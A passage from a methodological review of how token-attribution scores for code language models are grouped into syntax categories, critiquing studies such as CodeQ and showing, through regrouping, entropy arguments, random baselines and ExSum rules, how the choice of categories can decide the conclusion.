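The example also shows why identifiers come first. Raising one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.047, and doing the same for four tokens lowers it by 0.188. Frequent elements have a large effect because they contribute many terms to the sum.

Taken literally, the positive effects mean that predicting `lambda` better makes the model's overall predictions worse. The formula rules this out if everything else stays the same, so the estimates must reflect noise or some remaining difference between snippets. For example, code with predictable `lambda` functions may also contain many unusual names. Palacio and colleagues consider the positive value unsurprising for models that learned mainly from natural language, but CodeGen-Mono, which trained extensively on Python, also has a positive value.

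The researchers acknowledge that an unidentified confounder could bias the results. One obvious candidate is how conventional the code is, since familiar code would raise the probabilities of most tokens. As a safeguard, they replaced the real causes with unrelated placebo variables and repeated the estimate. This test can reveal whether the procedure finds effects where there are none, but it can't detect a missing confounder or a cause that is part of the outcome's definition.

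The analysis doesn't confirm calibration either, although the paper uses it for that purpose. Token probabilities and loss are linked whether or not the probabilities reliably indicate correctness. The paper also cites a separate study that found code-completion models fairly well calibrated, and that evidence is more relevant.

### Studies of attributions and attention

In *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023) averaged SHAP scores for five types of token: identifiers, keywords, operators, separators and literals (fixed values such as numbers). They examined CodeT5, CodeT5+ and CodeReviewer, models that revise, repair or translate programs. Identifiers and keywords had higher average importance than operators and separators. A type can't rank first in these averages merely by having many tokens, as it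 can in CodeQ's counts.

The team concluded that the models recognise grammar and structure. Khati and colleagues, by contrast, treat reliance on syntax as a sign of shallow processing. Importance scores cannot settle this disagreement, because a keyword can score high whether the model understands the program well or has memorised a sequence.

Copying could also explain why identifiers rank high. A revised program usually keeps most of the original names, and a model has to copy these from its input, whereas it can often infer a semicolon from the grammar. The models copied a great deal, and in one set of Android code reviews, CodeT5 returned its input unchanged in 40 per cent of cases, although the correct answer always contained a change.

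Memorisation may also affect the results. When Liu and colleagues removed test examples that closely resembled the training data, CodeT5+'s accuracy at translating C# into Java fell from 70.6 to 53.1 per cent. An average over the full test set may therefore partly reflect how models reproduce familiar programs.

Liu and colleagues checked their token importance scores by deleting tokens. In the Android set, removing the five lowest-scoring tokens from each input cut CodeT5+'s accuracy from 15.2 to 3 per cent, while removing five random tokens or the five highest-scoring ones brought it almost to zero. The scores therefore contained some information about which tokens the model relied on. But removing even the single lowest-scoring token lowered accuracy to 9.2 per cent, so a low score did not mean that a token was dispensable. The team never removed all identifiers or all separators for comparison,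 so the test does not directly check the ranking of token types.

Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues used attention weights to analyse CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models from 2020, on three tasks. These weights are internal numbers that determine how much a model draws on each input token at a given step. For each of seven categories, they divided the total weight by the number of tokens in the category. The division mattered because "others", mostly punctuation and fixed values, contained 54 to 59 per cent of all tokens, while method names made up less than 3 per cent.

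The ranking of categories depended on the task. When the models described a function in English, they paid most attention to its name and inputs. When they translated Java into C#, they paid more attention to tokens that belong to the programming language. Code repair fell between the two. A ranking from one task therefore doesn't reliably show what a model relies on in general. CodeQ's findings on completing Python functions may not apply to the same model when it repairs code.

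GraphCodeBERT, which was trained partly on how data moves through a program, attended more to structure than CodeBERT did. The researchers see this as a sign that the models learn what they should. However, the extra attention to structure evidently did not help GraphCodeBERT describe Java functions. It scored 5.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 17.7 for CodeBERT. Attention is also disputed as an explanation. Khati and colleagues reject it because a high attention weight does not prove that a token affected the output.

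### Results on larger and newer models

None of these four studies repeats its category results on a current large model. The largest model in the ASTrust study had 2.7 billion parameters, and Palacio and colleagues left out GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities they needed. Khati and colleagues point out that CodeQ can in principle be applied to any model that predicts text token by token, provided its weights are accessible, but this gives no reason to expect the same findings. The FeatureSHAP study tested newer models but scored requirements and statements instead of syntax categories.

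ASTrust would be easier to repeat than CodeQ, since it needs only one pass through existing code and the probabilities of its tokens. CodeQ would require researchers to retrain a large model on incomplete text, then show that the retraining had not changed which tokens the model uses. Until someone repeats this work on newer systems, there is little basis for applying the older category rankings to them.

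## How far does the choice of categories decide the conclusion?

Before grouping any scores, an analyst must choose a parser for the code and a set of tags for the natural language in it. The analyst also decides how fine the categories should be, where borderline tokens belong, and what to call the groups. The model doesn't determine these choices, and any of them can change the conclusion even when every token score stays the same.

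### Regrouping CodeQ's counts

Khati and colleagues combine many of CodeQ's programming-language categories into two larger groups, which they call semantic and non-semantic. Identifiers and errors belong to neither. For truncated functions, the semantic group has about 111,000 rationale tokens and the non-semantic group about 161,000. Most of the semantic tokens are structural tokens and statements, and most of the non-semantic ones are expressions.

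These totals seem to fit the claim that codeparrot-small prefers shallow syntax, but only if expressions count as non-semantic, which is debatable. The semantics of a program is what the program does when it runs, and an expression such as `total + price` computes a value. The 117,000 expression tokens make up nearly three quarters of the non-semantic group. If the analyst moves them to the semantic group, semantic tokens outnumber non-semantic ones by more than five to one.

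The paper's discussion treats structural tokens and statements as signs of shallow syntax, which implies that they belong in the non-semantic group. Moving them there leaves the semantic group almost empty. An analyst could also add identifiers to the semantic group, because programmers use names to show what a value stands for.

| Grouping | Semantic | Non-semantic | Semantic share |
|---|---|---|---|
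| As published | 111,000 | 161,000 | 41% |
| Expressions moved to semantic | 228,000 | 44,000 | 84% |
| Identifiers added to semantic | 180,000 | 161,000 | 53% |
| Structural tokens and statements moved to non-semantic | 15,000 | 257,000 | 6% |

Khati and colleagues concede that their choice of categories "could influence the results". With these counts, changing the categories can turn a clear majority of semantic tokens into a small minority.

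The names of the groups can affect the conclusion even if no category changes groups. If the paper had called the two groups "statements and structure" and "expressions and punctuation", after their largest members, the totals would still be 111,000 and 161,000, but few readers would take them as evidence about how deeply the model understands programs. The word "semantic" leads readers to that interpretation before anyone has tested it.

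### How the categories changed between versions

The first version of the CodeQ paper (March 2025) and the later one (January 2026) both study codeparrot-small, but they divide the categories differently.

In the 2025 version, Palacio and colleagues contrast "meaningless" with "meaningful" rationales. They give indentation, expressions, punctuation, errors and unknown tokens as examples of meaningless categories, and Boolean values, conditionals and asserts as examples of meaningful ones. Neither list of examples includes structural tokens or statements, which are among the most frequent categories. The 2026 version instead uses semantic and non-semantic groups and leaves errors out of both.

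This change greatly affects the share of tokens that count against the model. In the 2026 table, the non-semantic group makes up about 30 per cent of the roughly 530,000 programming-language tokens. The 2025 list also counts errors as meaningless, so applying it to the same table raises the meaningless share to about 63 per cent.

Indentation shows how hard it can be to follow a category from one version to the next. It was one of the most frequent categories in 2025. The abstract of the 2026 version still mentions it, but the table of counts has no row for it. A reader can't tell whether the team dropped these tokens or moved them to another category. The label "meaningless" is also questionable here, because Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop:

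```
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
print(total)
```

This program prints one number. If the last line were indented, it would print a running total after every item. A model that attends to indentation may therefore be following the program's logic.

The two versions also differ on natural language. Palacio and colleagues reported in 2025 that the code the model wrote did not, on the whole, depend on natural-language rationales, which they attributed to its training on source code alone. In 2026, Khati and colleagues concluded that the model shifts towards meaning in natural language when the prompt contains a description. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the analysis, new completions or the interpretation. Neither version tests how much of the difference is due to the change in categories.

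### Different grammars for the same sentences

Changing the grammar behind the categories can also change the conclusion about a model. The clearest evidence comes from natural language, where linguists disagree about how to draw a sentence's tree. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compares two conventions. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words, such as nouns and main verbs, directly to each other. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives a larger role to function words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs. In "She has chased it from the room", UD puts "chased" at the top of the tree and links it to "room". SUD puts "has" at the top and links "chased" to "from", which links to "room".

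The team examined two older language models, BERT and ELMo, in 13 languages. For each convention, they trained a probe, a small additional model, to reconstruct the tree from the language model's internal states. One part of the probe estimates how many steps separate two words in the tree, and another estimates how far each word is from the top. An algorithm then builds a tree from these estimates, and the score is the percentage of words attached to the right word.

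When the probe used all of BERT's layers, it scored 4 points higher on average with UD than with SUD. In the layers with the most accurate trees, UD's advantage exceeded 10 points for Italian and Japanese. But SUD fitted Basque better, and neither scheme was clearly better for Finnish, Korean or Turkish. A researcher who used only UD would rate BERT's ability to capture syntax higher than one who used only SUD, and the two would disagree about how Japanese compares with Basque.

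The SUD trees were converted from the UD trees without new annotation, so the difference between the scores comes from the convention. SUD trees are usually taller, with more steps between the top and the lowest word. Across languages, the increase in height correlated with UD's advantage at 0.82. Yet SUD trees aren't generally harder to learn. Ordinary parsers trained directly on each set of trees attached 89.9 per cent of words correctly for UD and 89.6 per cent for SUD.

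Kulmizev and colleagues studied links between words in a model's internal states, so their numbers don't apply to the category scores of code models. Programming languages also have an official grammar, so there is less to disagree about than in English, but the choice of parser still matters. CodeQ could count 36,600 punctuation tokens in its rationales only because Tree-sitter's tree includes punctuation. An analyst using Python's *ast* module, which omits it, would have to assign these tokens to the surrounding constructions or leave them out, and so could not conclude that the model relies on punctuation.

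### What the labels leave out

An explanation can only include categories that the analyst has labelled. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with a model that classifies photographs by scene. The explanation methods they tested run the model on a second collection of pictures in which people have labelled objects, then look for links between the labels and the model's behaviour. The researchers kept the model and methods the same but switched between two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal.

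One of the methods lists the objects that best predict the model's answer. For "corn field", its explanation included "field" and "plant" with ADE20k, but "tire" and "dog" with Pascal. Another method labels single neurons, and 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels with the two collections. One was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

The two collections contain different pictures as well as different labels, which probably accounts for part of the effect. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the choice of categories. The same problem arises for code when two teams study the same model using different categories and different samples of programs, as often happens. If their category rankings differ, it will be hard to tell whether the categories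 or the programs are responsible.

### How fine should the categories be?

Rankings by count depend heavily on how finely the categories divide the tokens. In CodeQ's table, expressions rank second, after errors. Splitting expressions evenly into comparisons, arithmetic and function calls would give each new category 39,000 tokens and put all three below identifiers and structural tokens.

Loops and conditionals illustrate the opposite case. In Python's grammar, `for` and `if` introduce statements, so an inventory could reasonably count both categories as statements. That would raise the count for statements from 26,500 to about 27,100, a change probably too small to notice. The table would then not show that the model rarely relies on loops, even though the rationales would be the same.

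An average per token is less sensitive than a count to the number of categories. Splitting a category into three similar parts cuts each count to a third but leaves the averages roughly unchanged. However, smaller categories have less stable averages, so a finer set of categories tends to produce more extreme values at both ends of the ranking.

An inventory can also be too fine for readers to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to pick out which concepts from a list appeared in a picture. Participants recognised 72 per cent of the relevant concepts when the list had 8 concepts, and 57 per cent when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32, and the researchers recommend this as an upper limit, although existing methods use hundreds or thousands. A list of syntax categories may be easier to use than a list of objects, since programmers know the terms, but the result still gives analysts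 a reason to merge categories, and each merger hides a difference that someone might need.

### Merging and dividing features on purpose

A company that has to explain its model could choose the categories that make the model look best. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how well this works for models that make predictions from tables of personal data. In their scenario, a lender has rejected Ann, a 30-year-old applicant who wants to know whether her age was the reason. SHAP gives age high importance, partly because 30 is unusually low in the lender's data. The lender then replaces exact ages with two ranges, under 50 and at least 50. Most applicants are under 50, so Ann's value now looks typical and its importance falls.

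The same thing happened with real census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important input. After the team divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and used the median age to represent each range, age fell to fifth place. The model had not changed, and both explanations agreed with its prediction.

Merging categories had a similar effect. In a second task, predicting who has public health insurance, the importance of race fell almost to zero when Hwang and colleagues combined White and Black people into one category and Asian people and everyone else into another. They suspect that being White was a strong signal on its own, which the merged category diluted.

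They then automated the search with a program that tried 300 sets of boundaries between age ranges and looked for the set that made age seem least important. The set had to keep a minimum level of fidelity, which the researchers define as the share of people for whom the explanation's scores still add up to the model's original prediction. Fidelity stayed above 88 per cent for age and reached at least 98 per cent for the merged racial categories. An auditor who checked only whether the explanations matched the predictions would therefore have found little wrong.

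Manipulating syntax categories would work somewhat differently from changing the age ranges. New age ranges alter the inputs to the SHAP calculation, so the original score for age can't be recovered from the new explanation. When a method groups token scores after calculating them, an auditor can try other groups and find out whether a conclusion depends on the choice of groups, but only if they have the scores and not just a finished chart.

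Regrouping token scores also doesn't reduce fidelity, because the category scores always add up to the same total as long as each token belongs to exactly one category. Checking the total therefore can't reveal a misleading set of categories. An analyst can divide even 20 categories into a "semantic" and a "non-semantic" group in about a million ways.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers call the general form of this difficulty the modifiable areal unit problem. Their data often describe areas such as counties, whose borders could have been drawn elsewhere. In 1979, Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor found a correlation of about 0.35 between the share of elderly people and the share of Republican voters across Iowa's 99 counties. By combining the counties into larger districts in different ways, they could produce correlations from −0.97 to +0.99 from the same people and votes.

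Geographers distinguish between a scale effect, where the result changes because the areas become larger or smaller, and a zoning effect, where it changes because the borders move while the number of areas stays the same. For syntax categories, splitting the expressions category into three is a change of scale, and moving identifiers from one category to another is a change of zoning.

A small invented example shows how zoning alone can reverse a result. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the tokens that a model predicts with more confidence also have more influence on later predictions. There are four kinds of token, with equally many tokens of each kind:

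| Kind of token | Mean confidence | Mean influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Keywords | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Numbers | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Operators | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Across the four kinds of token, confidence and influence have a correlation of zero. The analyst could group the tokens by appearance, putting words in one category and numbers and symbols in the other. Another sensible grouping separates the tokens the programmer chooses from those the programming language requires.

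| Grouping | Category | Mean confidence | Mean influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By appearance | Identifiers and keywords | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| By appearance | Numbers and operators | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| By origin | Identifiers and numbers | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| By origin | Keywords and operators | 0.7 | 0.15 |

With the first grouping, the category with higher confidence has more influence, but with the second it has less. An analyst who saw only one of these groupings would have no reason to suspect that the pattern came from the grouping.

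The range in Iowa was so wide because Openshaw and Taylor searched for extreme results, which an ordinary analyst doesn't do. Grammar also excludes most of the possible groupings of tokens. For example, nobody would group half of the commas with loops. But even a reasonable set of categories can decide the conclusion. Both groupings in the example are reasonable, as are several of the ways to regroup CodeQ's counts.

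### Why some grouping is unavoidable

Khati and colleagues defend their categories by arguing that any explanation people can use has to abstract from detail, and this is surely right. An analysis without syntax categories would still depend on someone's choice of units, because even tokens are groups of characters.

It is also normal for different sets of categories to give different results, because they are often used to answer different questions, such as one about the word `for` and one about the whole body of a loop. Problems arise when a conclusion no longer mentions the categories used. Anyone can check whether more rationale tokens are labelled as expressions than as statements under CodeQ's categories, but "the model prefers shallow syntax" is a claim about the model itself and needs support from more than one way of drawing the categories.

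Some sets of categories may also suit a model better than others. Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed that the concepts in an explanation should be easier to learn than what they explain, and found that many explanations fail this criterion. One explained the label "bathroom" with concepts such as "toilet", "shower" and "countertop", all of which were harder for a simple classifier to recognise than bathrooms were. If a model can't recognise a concept reliably, the concept is unlikely to be the basis of its answer. The researchers consider their criterion necessary but not sufficient. A similar test for code could measure, before a syntax category is used in an explanation, how easily a classifier can recognise it from a model's internal states.

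### Making the choice visible

The most direct safeguard is for the analyst to write down, before looking at any scores, the categories, the larger groups and their names, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. For CodeQ, this would have meant deciding in advance whether a rationale full of expressions indicates shallow or deep processing. Committing to these choices in advance prevents the analyst from adjusting the groups until a pattern appears, though the initial choices may still be poor.

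Other researchers can examine an inventory of categories only if they know exactly how it works. A published mapping should list the category of every node type in the syntax tree and name the parser and its version. It should also give the rules for difficult cases, such as tokens that span two nodes, nested constructions, and names that are also nouns. Palacio and colleagues put their code and experimental data online, so others could in principle regroup their results. Hwang and colleagues likewise want audits of machine-learning systems to cover decisions about data preparation as well as the finished model.

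Independent judgement can show which category assignments are doubtful. Four members of the CodeQ team reviewed their categories together, and they name the taxonomy as a possible threat to validity. But agreement within a team is a weak test, because its members share a purpose and discuss the difficult cases. Asking programmers outside the team to sort the node types separately, using the same definitions, would be more informative. If half of them place expressions under "semantic", the paper should not draw a conclusion that depends on whether expressions belong in that category.

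The analyst can then report the main result under several inventories, such as one finer than the original, one coarser, and one that moves the most disputed categories. They should all be reasonable, since enough strange inventories would make any result look fragile. A finding that holds under all of them deserves more confidence. For CodeQ, the share of semantic tokens fails this test, as it ranges from 6 to 84 per cent. The rarity of loops and conditionals holds up better, because their tokens stay rare however the analyst arranges the other categories. Even this result would change if the loop category included all the code inside a loop.

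An "unassigned" category keeps doubtful tokens from deciding a comparison unnoticed. In CodeQ's table, an analyst could use it for expressions, structural tokens and statements until there is a good reason to call them semantic or non-semantic. That would leave about 15,000 semantic tokens, 44,000 non-semantic ones and 213,000 unassigned. The comparison would then be inconclusive, because the unassigned tokens could make either group the larger one. The size of the unassigned category describes the inventory, not the model, so an analyst should not count these tokens as meaningless.

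## How can one check that a category summary matches the token scores?

A category summary discards most of the detail in the token scores, so readers need to know whether that detail would have changed the conclusion. To check this for CodeQ, Khati and colleagues measured the entropy of the rationales before and after grouping. For truncated functions, it fell from 18.18 to 9.74 bits. They take this drop as evidence that the category patterns are not an artefact of aggregation, but grouping lowers entropy even when the groups are arbitrary.

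### Why grouping lowers entropy

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain. For *n* possible outcomes, it is highest when all are equally likely, at log₂ *n* bits. If we draw one rationale token at random, the probability of each distinct token is its share of the rationale tokens. If half the rationale tokens are commas, a quarter are the name `a` and a quarter are the name `b`, the entropy is 1.5 bits. Merging both names into identifiers lowers it to 1 bit.

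Merging can never raise the entropy. Suppose two outcomes with probabilities *p* and *q* become one outcome with probability *p* + *q*. The other terms of the sum stay the same, so the entropy falls by

*p* log₂((*p* + *q*)/*p*) + *q* log₂((*p* + *q*)/*q*).

Both fractions are at least 1, so neither logarithm is negative. Any grouping is a series of such mergers, so it cannot raise the entropy.

The fall in entropy equals the average entropy inside the categories, weighted by their shares. In the example, identifiers make up half of the tokens and have an internal entropy of 1 bit, which accounts for the fall of 0.5 bits. A large fall therefore means the grouping discarded a lot of detail. Putting every token into a single category, such as "code", causes the largest possible fall because it reduces the entropy to 0.

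A random grouping can match CodeQ's reduction in entropy. If we split 1,024 equally likely tokens at random into 32 groups of 32, without regard to syntax, the entropy halves from log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

The proof assumes that a token always belongs to the same category, which isn't quite true of code. The token `a` can be an identifier in one line and a determiner in a docstring. If a text contained only `a`, under these two labels, its token entropy would be 0 but its category entropy could be as high as 1 bit. The exception hardly matters with thousands of different tokens and about 30 categories, because the entropy over 30 categories is at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits.

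Adding a random baseline by shuffling the category labels among the rationale tokens wouldn't fix the check. Shuffling doesn't change the number of tokens in each category, and the category entropy depends only on these numbers, so it stays the same.

### Entropies above the maximum

Entropy over 30 categories can be at most 4.9 bits, so something is wrong with the published figures. The category entropies for the four sets of prompts are between about 9.7 and 10 bits, roughly twice that maximum. The average counts that Khati and colleagues publish for truncated functions give only about 3.0 bits.

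The reported entropies might describe pairs of a source category and a predicted category. The 900 possible pairs allow at most 9.81 bits, but the highest reported entropies exceed this. The others would require nearly all pairs to be about equally common, yet many of the published links between categories are zero. The calculation might also have treated individual probability values, instead of categories, as the outcomes. A list of 1,024 different values has an entropy of 10 bits regardless of what the values describe.

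The token-level figure is also hard to explain. An entropy of 18.18 bits requires at least 297,000 different tokens, even if all are equally frequent. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows at most 15.6 bits, and a small model trained only on Python is unlikely to have a vocabulary six times as large. Pairs of tokens could reach 18.18 bits, but the paper describes both entropies as based on the frequencies of single tokens and single categories. Even a corrected entropy would fall after grouping, so the drop could not show that the categories are meaningful.

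### The sixfold rise in the median

Grouping alone also can't explain the sixfold rise in median probability that Khati and colleagues report, from below 0.012 for tokens to about 0.07 for categories, because the median of all the values cannot lie below every category's median. For truncated functions, only particles (small words such as "up" in "give up") have a median that low, at 0.0103, and they contribute about three of the more than half a million tokens per trial, too few to noticeably move the overall median. The next lowest category median is 0.0252, so the token-level median should be around 0.025 or higher.

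The 2025 version of the paper suggests how the two calculations may have differed. In that version, Palacio and colleagues report that most probabilities in the frequent categories are concentrated around 0.01, while the mean of most categories is around 0.06. Such a gap is normal when a few values are much higher than the rest. For example, the values 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.26 have a median of 0.01 and a mean of 0.06. If each category figure in the 2026 version is the median of the trials' averages, the sixfold rise is mostly the difference between a mean and a median.

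Unequal weights could have the same effect. Suppose a comma occurs 90 times with a value of 0.07, and 20 rare names occur once each with a value of 0.01. The median over all 110 occurrences is 0.07. If the analyst first calculates one value for each of the 21 different tokens, the median of those values is 0.01.

Neither explanation is certain, but a comparison would show whether grouping by syntax adds anything. The team could apply the same statistic to the same values under both the syntax categories and random ones. If the random categories also reach 0.07, syntax does not explain the rise.

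### How much variation lies between categories?

A category average is a good summary if tokens in the same category have similar scores and tokens in different categories do not. An analyst can measure this by dividing the variation in the token scores into a part between categories and a part within them. If category *c* has *n*_c tokens with a mean of *m*_c, and the mean of all tokens is *m*, the share between categories is

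Σ *n*_c (*m*_c − *m*)² / Σ (*a*ᵢ − *m*)²,

where the upper sum runs over categories and the lower one over tokens. The share is 1 if every token has exactly its category's average score, and 0 if all categories have the same average.

Suppose four identifiers score 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, and four operators score 0.1 each. Both categories have a mean of 0.1, so the share of variation that the categories explain is 0. A chart of the means would show two equal bars, which match the score of every operator but are not close to the score of any identifier.

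CodeQ's published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in token scores the categories account for. The six largest programming-language categories contain about 94 per cent of the programming-language tokens, and their medians all lie between 0.058 and 0.066. The 2025 version gives standard deviations below 0.13 for the probabilities within categories. If the true standard deviation were only 0.05, and the medians are close to the means, the differences between these six categories would account for about 0.2 per cent of the variation. A reader could then infer almost nothing about a token's score from whether it is an expression or a statement.

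When the categories capture a low share of the variation in token scores, their averages can still be correct, but they don't describe typical tokens. A claim about a category therefore needs to include the spread of its scores. The share also depends on the number of categories. Splitting a category never lowers the share, which reaches 1 when every token is its own category.

### One particle and the category of particles

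An example from the 2025 version of CodeQ shows that a token can have a strong effect even when its category has little. In the abstract, Palacio and colleagues use the particle "at" as their example of a less meaningful input that strongly affects the model's output, in this case conditionals. But in their global map of influences, particles had minimal impact, and they are among the least frequent categories in the rationales.

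One "at" may have strongly influenced one conditional even if particles in general had little influence. The map covers truncated functions, whose prompts contain few particles because they have no separate English description. When the prompt included a description as well as code, most of the particles' probabilities were around 0.2, far above those of the frequent categories, and they varied more than those of any other category.

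Readers can't tell from the abstract which of these findings describes the model. They would need to know how many conditionals the model predicted, how many of their rationales contained "at", and how many different prompts these came from. They would also need to check the label, since "at" is usually a preposition in English and CodeQ has a separate category for prepositions.

### Random categories

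A random-category baseline repeats the analysis with meaningless categories of the same sizes. The analyst keeps the token scores fixed, shuffles the category labels, and recalculates the category scores. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how often chance alone produces a result as extreme as the real one.

The eight scores in the example above are few enough to list every possibility. There are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. They differ only in which scores share a group with the 0.4:

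| Scores grouped with 0.4 | Number of groupings | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| three scores of 0.1 | 4 | 37.5% |
| two of 0.1 and one of 0 | 18 | 16.7% |
| one of 0.1 and two of 0 | 12 | 4.2% |
| three of 0 | 1 | 0% |

The division into identifiers and operators, in the last row, explains the least variation of all 35 groupings. Two random categories explain 14.3 per cent of the variation here on average. Even a share of 37.5 per cent would be weak evidence for a pair of categories, because 4 of the 35 groupings reach it.

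On average, *k* random categories explain (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of the variation among *N* tokens. For 30 categories, this is about 10 per cent with 300 tokens but only 0.03 per cent with 100,000. In a large dataset, almost any real categories will explain more than random ones, so the analyst should also ask whether the difference is large enough to matter.

The result can depend on whether the analyst shuffles category labels across the whole dataset or only within each function. In CodeQ, exceptions have a median score of 0.187 from about 43 tokens per trial. If token scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, the average of 43 tokens drawn at random from the whole dataset will usually fall within 0.04 of the overall average, so exceptions would stand out clearly. But the 43 tokens may all come from two or three functions in which every token scores high. Shuffling labels only within each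 function would reveal this, because the random categories would score high too.

A stricter shuffle keeps identical tokens together, for example by moving all the commas to one random category and all the `return` tokens to another. The punctuation category might beat an ordinary shuffle just because commas behave like other commas. If it also beats the stricter shuffle, commas probably have something in common with brackets and colons, as the category implies.

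### ExSum: coverage, validity and sharpness

One can also test a summary by turning it into a prediction about individual tokens. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) do this in *ExSum* with rules that each cover certain tokens and give a range in which their scores should lie. Their first case study uses SHAP scores for a RoBERTa language model trained to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. The scores are scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

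In one sentence, "memorable" has a score of 0.48 and "for" has a score of −0.02. A reader could easily conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores stop words, the frequent function words such as "for" and "the". Zhou and colleagues turn the first half of this conclusion into a rule: every word more positive than "memorable" has a score between 0.479 and 1. They evaluate a rule with three measures:

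- Coverage is the share of tokens to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of these tokens whose scores lie in the stated range.
- Sharpness is 1 minus the probability that a score drawn at random from all tokens would lie in that range.

The rule about positive words has a coverage of 1.6 per cent. Its predictions are very precise, with a sharpness of 99.8 per cent, but almost always wrong, with a validity of 3.1 per cent. Widening the predicted range of scores to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4 per cent but lowers sharpness to 28.6 per cent, because about 71 per cent of all words, positive or not, have scores in that range.

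The second half of the conclusion is not much more accurate, since only 64 per cent of stop words have scores between −0.05 and 0.05. To reach a validity of 90 per cent, the researchers had to widen the range to between −0.07 and 0.12 on average. They suspect that stop words often score above zero because removing them, as SHAP does, makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the model rates ungrammatical sentences as more negative.

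Zhou and colleagues then wrote nine rules that together cover every word. They used 300 sentences to write the rules and adjust the ranges, aiming for a validity of 90 per cent, and tested the rules on another 1,910 sentences. Where two rules apply to the same word, one takes precedence. The table shows some of the rules, with figures in percentages. The last column, gain over chance, is validity minus the validity that random scores would have, which is 100 minus sharpness.

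| Words | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2 | 91.6 | 83.5 | 75.1 |
| Strongly positive words | 5.1 | 91.9 | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| Names of people | 2.4 | 90.9 | 28.4 | 19.3 |
| Stop words | 47.5 | 90.8 | 23.5 | 14.3 |
| Words without sentiment | 17.1 | 90.0 | 15.6 | 5.6 |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4 | 91.2 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| All nine rules, new sentences | 100 | 89.4 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

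The validity figures are nearly equal because the researchers aimed for 90 per cent, so the categories differ mainly in sharpness. "Strongly negative adjective" is an informative category for this model, but "weakly positive word" gives almost no information about a word's score, even though its rule is right 91 per cent of the time. The last three categories before the total in the table cover 80 per cent of the words, and their rules do at most 14 points better than chance.

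Before settling on their rule about names, Zhou and colleagues expected names to help positive predictions, because they had seen a few names of actors and directors with positive scores. Across the full set of 300 sentences, however, the scores of names were mostly small, between −0.06 and 0.1. The team also simulated readers who generalise from only a few explanations. A range fitted to the positive words in one randomly chosen sentence was valid for 45 per cent of positive words on average, but the result varied widely between sentences. With ten sentences, the average rose to 75 per cent.

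An analyst could write similar rules for code, for example that identifiers score between 0.05 and 0.15. In the earlier example, this rule would be valid for none of the four identifiers, although their average is 0.1. The same rule for operators would be valid for all four. ExSum suits graded scores better than plain rationales, where most tokens score 0. If 95 per cent of tokens score 0, a rule that every token scores 0 would look excellent, even though it doesn't distinguish between categories. It would be 95 per cent valid. Its sharpness would also be about 95 per cent, because the full definition removes a token's own score from the range before calculating how common the range is.

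### Predicting the scores of new tokens

The test on new sentences is useful on its own, even without ranges and rules. An analyst can calculate category averages on half of the programs and use them to predict the token scores in the other half. A suitable measure is

1 − Σ (*a*ᵢ − category average)² / Σ (*a*ᵢ − overall average)²,

with both averages from the first half and both sums over the second. A perfect prediction gives 1. A result of 0 means that the categories predict no better than the overall average, and a negative result means that they predict worse, as can happen when a rare category had a few unusual scores in the first half. The split should keep whole projects together, because functions from one project often share names and style.

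The analyst should also try predicting each token's score from the same token's earlier scores. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in their second case study, in which a BERT model judged whether two questions had the same meaning. Using LIME scores, they wrote 11 rules from 500 pairs of questions. They then made a second set of rules by giving each word in those pairs a range around its average score, and chose ranges that made both sets about equally sharp.

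| Rules | Number | Validity, original pairs | Validity, new pairs | Coverage, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 11 | 90.3% | 90.0% | 100% |
| By word | over 2,000 | 90.8% | 84.4% | 82.3% |

This is good evidence for categories, which predicted new scores better than individual words did and also covered words that hadn't occurred before. But the successful categories were designed for the task. The most important distinction was whether a word occurs in both questions or only one, which no part-of-speech tag records. For matching words, the rules predicted that both copies would have similar scores. For code, a category such as "names that already occur in the prompt" might predict token scores better than "identifiers".

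The rules also had to separate positive predictions from negative ones. The scores of matching words were within 0.07 of each other in about 90 per cent of cases when the model predicted that two questions differed in meaning, but the margin had to be 0.18 when it predicted that they had the same meaning. Question marks and stop words showed the same pattern. Averaging over both kinds of prediction would have hidden this difference, so if the categories predict token scores badly, an analyst should check whether the scores depend on the model's output before deciding that the categories are at fault.

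### A second attribution method

All of these checks take the token scores as given. A category summary can match those scores perfectly and still reflect the attribution method more than the model if another method assigns different scores to the same tokens.

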